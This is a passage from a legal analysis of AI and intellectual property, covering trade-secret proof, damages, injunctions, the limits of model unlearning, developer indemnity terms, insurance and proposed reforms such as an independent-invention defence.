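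A clean model proves less if the developer trains it only after being sued. If it also produces the glue maker's recipe, that shows a model could have worked the recipe out without the leaked manual, but the accused model may still have learned it from the manual. Clean training also doesn't help a patent defendant, except perhaps to answer an accusation of deliberate copying.

### Proving that someone used a secret

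Even proof that a company received a secret does not establish that it used all or a substantial part of it. Cunningham (2025), in *Coda Development s.r.o. v. Goodyear Tire & Rubber Company*, upheld a ruling that threw out a jury verdict of $64 million over self-inflating tyres. Coda had shared technical information with Goodyear, and the jury found that Goodyear had misappropriated five secrets. The Federal Circuit found the evidence of use inadequate for four of them:

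- For one secret, Coda's expert called Goodyear's design a "perfect knock-off" but did not adequately support that conclusion.
- For two others, Coda pointed to only two of eight and two of seven components, and did not refute Goodyear's argument that they were already public.
- For a set of test results, Coda relied on an email that contained only some of them and on the fact that Goodyear's project went ahead soon afterwards.

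The fifth secret, the best place for the pump, was already public as Coda had defined it. Three of the others also failed for vagueness, because Coda had listed components or functions without explaining the knowledge behind them. An owner suing over a model could lose for the same reason. A court can compare details such as "2.4% catalyst, 140°C, nine minutes", but not a goal such as "our method of training models to reason".

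Fast development can help prove copying when other evidence supports it. *The Black Box Problem In AI Trade Secret Litigation* (Tishler, 2026) discusses *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), in which a self-driving car company accused its former chief executive's start-up of stealing trade secrets. WeRide's expert said nobody could have independently developed the abilities the start-up showed ten weeks after a WeRide engineer left. The start-up had also put its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide, where WeRide's code would work. The judge granted an injunction before trial. Tishler also describes a case in which two programs had the same bugs, which are hard to explain without copying. Fast development is weaker evidence now that coding models can shorten months of work, but shared mistakes remain persuasive.

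Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in *xAI v. OpenAI* in February 2026, before such evidence could be tested. Eight xAI engineers and executives allegedly left for OpenAI in the summer of 2025, and xAI accused two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, of taking source code and other confidential material. Tishler (2026), in *XAI V. OpenAI*, explains that under California law neither possessing a secret nor being likely to use it in a new job is misappropriation. Lin wrote in her order that allegations about "the conduct of OpenAI itself" were "notably absent" (Courthouse News Service, *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft*, 2026).

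An order xAI had won earlier made its case harder. The order barred Li from working at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information, and OpenAI withdrew his job offer. Because Li never started work, xAI had no basis for saying that OpenAI had used any of that information through him.

In March xAI asked for six months to investigate. Lin refused, saying it should have done so before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). xAI's next complaint focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed it on 15 June without permission to try again, according to *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Stempel, 2026). She found no adequate basis for inferring that OpenAI had induced Li to reveal secrets or that its engineers knew he might have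 done so. Li, whom xAI is suing separately, denies wrongdoing.

The rulings leave open whether OpenAI's models contain anything of xAI's. xAI needed access to OpenAI's systems to look for its own code, but it first had to allege facts connecting OpenAI to the secrets. This rule is hard on a plaintiff with a good claim, but without it a company could search a competitor's systems whenever an engineer left to work there.

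### Who holds the evidence

| What the owner needs to prove | Who holds the best evidence | Effect on the case |
|---|---|---|
| Steps inside a hosted model | Developer | The owner usually needs discovery |
| Steps inside published weights | Anyone who downloads them | The owner can test before suing, but experts may disagree |
| A process used to make a physical product | Manufacturer | Section 295 may make the manufacturer disprove infringement |
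| A text's presence in the training data | Developer | Extraction may let the owner sue before seeing the records |
| An employee's taking of a secret | Former employer and employee | The claim against the employee is often easier |
| A new employer's use of the secret | New employer | The claim may fail before discovery |

A defendant that destroys evidence can lose the advantage of controlling it. In *WeRide*, the start-up destroyed evidence, and in 2020 the judge penalised it by ending the case against it in WeRide's favour. A developer that deletes logs under a routine policy before it has reason to expect a lawsuit is much safer. Once a lawsuit is likely, the developer should preserve the weights, training records and relevant logs, even if it expects them to help the other side.

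## Who pays: damages, indemnities and proposals for reform

Someone has to bear the cost when a model infringes a right without anyone intending it. A court decides what the defendant owes and whether it must stop infringing. Contracts and insurance may then shift the loss to someone else, and several scholars propose changing the rules that allocate it.

### What an unwitting infringer owes

A patent owner who wins is entitled to at least a reasonable royalty. Oswald quotes a 2004 ruling that courts must award compensatory damages "regardless of the intent, culpability or motivation of the infringer". To set the royalty, a court usually imagines a negotiation just before the infringement began, in which both sides accept that the patent is valid and infringed.

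Suppose a trucking company's AI planner starts using a patented method that saves $0.50 of fuel a trip, and the company makes 2 million trips a year. A court might find that the parties would have agreed on a royalty of $0.20 a trip, or $400,000 a year. It would probably choose a much lower figure if the company could have paid $100,000 to have the planner retrained to save nearly as much fuel with an unpatented method. The patent owner can claim damages for infringement up to six years before the lawsuit. Owners who sell patented products without marking them often lose damages for the time before they gave notice, but that rule does not apply to patents that claim only methods.

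Managing IP's *What is the impact of AI on patent infringement?*, an article on Chinese law sponsored by the law firm Liu Shen, argues that courts awarding damages should at least consider whether the infringement was foreseeable. Royalty damages in American law leave little room for this, because they are based on the value of the use rather than the user's fault.

A US court may increase patent damages up to threefold, but in *Halo v. Pulse* (2016) the Supreme Court reserved this for egregious conduct, typically willful infringement. The Court judged culpability by what the infringer knew at the time, so a company cannot excuse deliberate infringement with a defence its lawyers thought of later. The haulier does not face increased damages while nobody there knows of the patent. If it receives a detailed letter about the patent and carries on without reasonable grounds for believing it is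 not liable, it may owe up to triple damages for the period after the letter.

A copyright owner can claim its losses and the infringer's profits. If it registered the work in time, it can instead choose statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. A developer's exposure therefore depends mostly on the number of works. If its model infringes 1,000 registered books, the developer could have to pay between $750,000 and $150 million in statutory damages. The *Bartz* settlement was about $3,000 per book, four times the minimum.

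A court may reduce statutory damages to as little as $200 a work if the infringer did not know, and had no reason to believe, that it was infringing. The greeting-card company that printed a poet's lines from a chatbot could ask for this reduction. A developer that trained on the poet's book usually could not, because a defendant with access to a published copy with a copyright notice cannot reduce damages by claiming innocence. Lemley and Cooper observe that models often memorize these notices even when they memorize nothing else in a book.

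Trade secret law is the most lenient of the three. A company owes nothing for the time before it had reason to know that the secret was stolen, and a federal court can add a punitive award of up to twice the damages only if the misappropriation was willful and malicious.

### What an order to stop would require

Until 2006, a patent owner who won a case almost always got an injunction. In *eBay v. MercExchange*, the Supreme Court held that the owner must show irreparable injury, that money would not adequately compensate for it, that the balance of hardships favours an injunction, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest. A competing haulier that is losing customers to the infringing planner has a fair chance of meeting this test. A foundation that only licenses patents has a weaker case because it already accepts money for their use, and a court may set a royalty for future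 use instead.

The Copyright Act also lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies. Lemley and Cooper point out that a model whose weights are a copy is presumably subject to this remedy, which the New York Times has requested against OpenAI's models. They think courts have good equitable reasons to refuse it. A model that has memorized 50 novels also has many lawful uses, so destroying it would usually be disproportionate.

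The available responses do different things for a patented method and for memorized material:

| Response | Patented method | Memorized text or secret |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the outputs | No help if the model still performs the steps | Blocks many copies on a hosted service, but leaves the weights unchanged |
| Train the existing model to drop the behaviour | Works if tests show that a claimed step has gone | Often hides the material without removing it |
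| Retrain from the start without the material | The new model may find the same method again | The most reliable, if every copy is left out |
| Destroy the model | Stops the infringement | Stops it, along with every lawful use |

The first column depends on what infringes. The haulier's planner infringes by performing the patented steps, so hiding the route from the driver would not stop the infringement. Removing the patent from the training data may not stop it either, because a new planner rewarded for fast routes could learn the same method. The developer would have to penalize the patented steps in training or replace that part of the planner with ordinary code. Under *TiVo v. EchoStar* (2011), a redesigned product violates an injunction if it still infringes and is not more than colourably different from the old one. A developer that cannot tell which steps its retrained planner performs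 therefore risks contempt of court.

For memorized text, researchers have tried "unlearning", which alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain material, with discouraging results. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that models treated with unlearning methods designed to preserve their other abilities retained an average of 21% of the knowledge the methods were meant to remove. When the researchers stored the same models' weights at lower precision, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. Shengyuan Hu and colleagues found in the same year that training an unlearned model on general encyclopedia text about Harry Potter could make it output memorized passages from the books again. Finetuning on Murakami's novels similarly brought back other authors' text in the 2026 experiments, although the developers there had only suppressed the text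 and had not tried to unlearn it.

Leaving material out of the training data works better than trying to remove it from the model later. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered hazardous biology out of a model's training data, and the model resisted relearning it through 10,000 steps of further training. It could still use the information when someone put it in the prompt. Likewise, filtering out a glue recipe would not prevent a model from using the recipe if an employee pasted it into a prompt.

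Lemley and Cooper conclude that completely removing information from an existing model is very difficult and perhaps impossible, and that attempts can damage its other abilities. An order to remove everything a model has memorized would also be hard to obey, because the developer would first have to find it. Cooper's group used more than a year of graphics-processor time to test Llama models on about 0.1% of the books in one pirated collection. A court could more sensibly name the works, require a filter on the hosted service, and order the developer to exclude them from the next model.

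### What the developers promise to pay

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer one to paying business customers, but people who use a free chatbot generally get none. The table gives the companies' standard terms in 2025. The companies revise these terms often, and large customers negotiate their own.

| Developer | Claims over training | Claims over outputs | Patents | What can void the output indemnity |
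|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Covered | Covered for API and enterprise customers | Not excluded by name | Knowing or having reason to know of infringement; ignoring filters or citations; altering the output or combining it with other products; lacking rights to the input |
| Anthropic | Covered | Covered | Excludes practising a patented invention contained in an output | Altering or combining the output; the customer's own input; knowing or having reason to know of infringement |
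| Google | Covered | Covered if unmodified | Not excluded by name | Knowing or having reason to know of infringement; ignoring filters or citations; continued use after a claim |

These promises protect customers much better against copyright claims than against patent claims. Suppose a factory asks a chatbot how to cure rubber faster and follows the patented schedule it receives. Anthropic's terms exclude the claim outright. OpenAI could argue that the factory combined the output with a rubber press that OpenAI did not supply. Google could argue that only the factory's use of the schedule infringes, not the written schedule itself. A customer is better protected if the accused method runs inside the developer's own service, because the relevant promise is then the one that covers claims against the service itself.

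### Watson's clause

Watson proposes an indemnity written for the case where a system learns a patented method after the sale. The seller covers the buyer for direct infringement by the system if the buyer:

1. installs updates within a month of the seller's request;
2. tells the seller about any new inventions it knows the system has made; and
3. does not infringe a patented method in bad faith.

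A buyer that breaks any condition loses the whole indemnity. Watson applies the clause to an example in which a weather company buys a forecasting system from IBM and the system then learns a patented way of predicting storms. The weather company bears the loss if it skips an update, or if it reads the patent and steers the system towards the same method. IBM bears the loss if the company installs every update, reports new methods and has a patent attorney check them.

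In another of her examples, the company reports the new method but does not consult an attorney, and Watson says the company would be liable. But her clause does not require a consultation, so as worded, this buyer keeps its indemnity. She also writes as though courts would hold IBM liable in place of the buyer. Their contract cannot stop the patent owner from suing the buyer, which would have to pay and then recover the money from IBM. If the seller is a start-up that has closed, the buyer cannot recover anything under the indemnity.

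The division of work is still sensible, because the seller can change the software and the buyer can see how it behaves in use, so each can do its own task more cheaply than the other could. Two changes would improve the clause. The buyer should lose its protection for missing an update only if the update would have prevented the infringement. The buyer should also have to run agreed tests, because if it must report only "known" inventions, it can avoid that duty by never looking for them.

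### Kline's controls

Kline, writing for Bloomberg Government, recommends four internal controls for companies that buy AI services. A company should define an "LLM-derived method" in its AI policy, so that staff treat a manufacturing process or test protocol differently from a summary of the literature. It should give staff a quick way to reach a patent lawyer, such as a short form, because they will avoid anything that feels as if it will halt their work. It should record when a project adopts a method from a model. It should also ask its AI supplier directly about patent indemnity, since a copyright indemnity does not protect a company that uses a patented process.

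Keeping the record is a risk, because a patent owner can demand it in a lawsuit. But it shows only that a method came from a model, not that the company knew of a patent, and it may establish that the company did not know of the patent before the letter. A larger problem is that the controls depend on somebody reading the method and deciding to adopt it. When a planner changes its own steps, there is no written method to send to the lawyers.

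### When no indemnity applies

Without an indemnity, the loss stays with whichever infringer the right holder sues. For a patented method run on downloaded weights, that is the user. US courts have generally refused to let one patent infringer recover part of the damages from another. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, merchants implicitly promise that their goods are free of rightful infringement claims at delivery. Software suppliers routinely disclaim this promise, and licences for free weights usually disclaim every warranty. It is also doubtful that a hosted service counts as goods, and a model that infringed nothing at delivery might not breach the promise if it later learned to infringe.

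Insurance covers little of this liability. The standard American general liability policy already excludes patent and trade secret claims, and it covers copyright infringement only in the policyholder's own advertisements. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts forms that many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, including one that removes advertising cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies that applies to nearly any use of AI. Companies can buy separate intellectual property insurance, but they would need to check whether it covers methods that a model learned and nobody at the company chose.

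### An independent-invention defence

Many scholars would let a patent defendant escape liability by proving that it invented the method independently. In *The Independent-Invention Defense in Intellectual Property*, Maurer and Scotchmer (1998) argue that the threat of reinvention would push patent owners to license more and charge less, while still leaving them enough to pay for their research.

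Here is an example of their model with hypothetical numbers. Buyers purchase a − p million units at price p, each unit costs c to make, and a − c is $8. Inventing the product costs $5 million, and so does reinventing it.

- A monopolist would charge $4 above cost and earn $16 million.
- If a rival reinvented the product, each firm would earn about $7.1 million. The rival would recover its $5 million, so it would enter.
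- To prevent this, the owner licenses n firms at a royalty r. A newcomer would then earn (a − c + nr)² ÷ (n + 3)².
- With one licensee paying $0.90 a unit, that is about $4.95 million, which is too little to pay for reinvention.

Nobody duplicates the research, the price falls to about $3 above cost, and the owner still collects $14.9 million through the royalty and a fixed fee.

The result depends on reinvention being expensive. In the published version, Maurer and Scotchmer (2002) limit their claim to industries where reinvention costs at least half as much as the original invention, and AI may push the cost below that. If a model could find the method for $50,000 of computing, the owner in this example would need at least 33 licensees to keep newcomers out and would collect at most $1.8 million on a $5 million investment. Where models do the inventing, this possible fall in cost is the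 best objection to the defence.

*Independent Invention as a Defense to Patent Infringement* (Vermont, 2006) proposes a narrower defence that depends on timing. The second inventor must finish before receiving notice of the first invention, and a published patent application counts as notice even if the second inventor never saw it. Vermont uses Bayes' theorem to argue that when two inventors reach the same result at about the same time, a full patent was probably a larger reward than the invention needed. For example, if full patents over-reward 40% of inventions, and near-simultaneous invention occurs for 30% of those and 5% of the rest, then an invention that two people reached at about the same time has an 80% chance of being over-rewarded.

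Vermont answers the fear that defendants would fake their inventions by pointing out that fraud over who invented first has been rare and suggesting that courts demand corroborated evidence. Vermont also accepts the concern that first inventors might publish at once to shut out rivals, but counts this as a benefit because rivals would stop duplicating the work sooner.

Either version could matter a great deal, judging by how rarely patent owners allege copying and courts find it. Cotropia and Lemley (2008), in *Copying in Patent Law*, found that 10.9% of 193 patent complaints alleged copying. In software, only 3% did. Among 1,871 cases with court opinions from 2006 to early 2008, courts found copying in only 33, or 1.76%. Two-thirds of those 33 involved generic drugs, whose makers have to copy the active ingredient. Courts usually don't need to decide whether a defendant copied, so these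 figures don't prove that the other defendants invented independently. But patent owners had good reason to allege copying when they could, because it helps to show willfulness.

Merges (2014) defends the present rule, that patent infringement doesn't require copying, on two grounds. People often absorb ideas without remembering where they came from, so a patent owner may be unable to prove real copying. And if copying mattered, companies would keep outside information away from their researchers so that they could deny it. Both points are stronger for AI. A trained model has absorbed far more than any engineer, and its developer could strip patents and technical papers from the training data for the same reason. That would make the model worse at engineering and defeat much of the purpose of publishing patents.

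### Could a model trained on patents qualify?

Under Vermont's rule, the content of the training data would usually not matter. Suppose an inventor files an application in January 2025 and the patent office publishes it 18 months later, in July 2026. A company whose model found the method in March 2026 could use the defence, but one whose model found it that August could not, even if the model had never processed a patent. The planner that learned a method patented in 2019 would have found it years too late. Vermont also requires the second inventor to conceive the invention, and American law recognizes only people as inventors, so Congress would have to say whose conception counts when a model finds the method.

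Under Maurer and Scotchmer's broader defence, liability would depend on the training data. They expect defendants to prove independence with a clean room. A model trained on the patent in suit would fail that test, but one trained on thousands of other patents could pass if nothing in its data described the invention. The developer should bear the burden of proof because it holds the training records.

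*Should Patent Infringement Require Proof of Copying?*, Lemley's response to Vermont, suggests that it may be time to require such proof. Lemley also considers less drastic changes to the law on willfulness, prior user rights, evidence of obviousness and injunctions. Limiting remedies suits methods that a model has learned particularly well. Legal economists often ask who could have prevented a harm at the lowest cost, because liability gives that person a reason to act. Before anyone complains, the patent owner knows the claims but not what the planner does, and the haulier knows neither. Once the owner has sent a letter, whoever controls the weights can test and retrain the planner. Awarding damages only from the date of the letter would encourage owners to write early. The main weakness of this rule is that an owner cannot complain about a method hidden on a private server, so the infringer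 would pay nothing until someone noticed.

### A duty of care

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) note that many legal rules depend on a state of mind, which they think AI programs lack. Those rules might let companies escape liability by using software in place of people. They propose that the law presume a program intends the foreseeable consequences of what it does, and hold the companies behind it to reasonable care. Where liability is already strict for people, it would stay strict for AI.

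One copyright proposal would grant fair use only to developers that take reasonable steps to prevent infringement. These include filters that block long copied passages, checks on prompts that contain unlicensed works, and updates when a copyright owner complains. The developer is the right target because it holds the training data and can compare outputs with the originals more easily than a user who has never seen them.

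But an author whose poem gets past a good filter would get nothing under this proposal, and courts would have to keep deciding which filters are good enough. The proposal also works poorly for patents. Liability for direct infringement would remain strict, so the haulier would be no better off, while a developer might be liable for inducement because it should have known what its model would do. No filter can match a hidden series of steps against millions of claims. *Cox* and *Hikma* have since moved secondary liability towards requiring actual intent, so such a duty would now have to come from Congress.

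*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) instead proposes a list of factors for deciding when a particular legal doctrine should treat AI conduct as intentional, without making the AI a legal person. In a patent case, a company could then face triple damages even though nobody there knew of the patent. That is hard to reconcile with *Halo*'s focus on what the infringer knew.

### Patent clearance before training

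Kline reports a call for companies to carry out freedom-to-operate analysis before training models on scientific literature. Manufacturers commission this analysis before a launch to find patents their product might infringe. Kline agrees, but adds that users create risk too.

Patent clearance is difficult before training because it compares a known product with patent claims, and there is not yet a method to compare. Vermont, drawing on practice in Washington in the early 2000s, estimated that a patent opinion cost perhaps $10,000 to $150,000. At the lower price, opinions on 1,000 of the methods a general model might suggest would cost $10 million, and users could still ask for methods those opinions did not cover.

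Clearance makes more sense for a narrow model, such as one that controls a rubber press, and at the point of use. The factory knows which schedule it will run, in which country and on what scale, so it can commission one opinion on one method. The deployer can therefore usually prevent infringement at the lowest cost when people can read the method, and this also supports Kline's controls.

### Changing what counts as a copy

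Lemley and Cooper would prefer copyright law to ignore copies in a model's weights and regulate what the model outputs. They would delete the word "reproduced" from the statute's definition of a copy. Without a new statute, courts could extend the rulings that a few seconds of buffered video is not a copy, or treat text that nobody can practically extract as too trivial to infringe.

The change would remove an odd result of present law, under which a developer that publishes its weights may owe more than one that keeps the same weights private. The two scholars themselves object that reopening the Copyright Act might make it worse, given the influence of industry lobbyists.

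The wording is also a problem, because deleting "reproduced" would still leave objects from which people can *perceive* a work with the aid of a machine. The Munich court held that people can perceive lyrics in a model by prompting it, so Congress would have to exclude weights expressly. Publishing a file that prints a whole novel on request would then be lawful, and after *Cox* the novelist would usually have to pursue the people who typed the prompts. The developer could have prevented those copies far more cheaply by removing duplicates of the novel before training, but the exclusion would give it less reason to do so.
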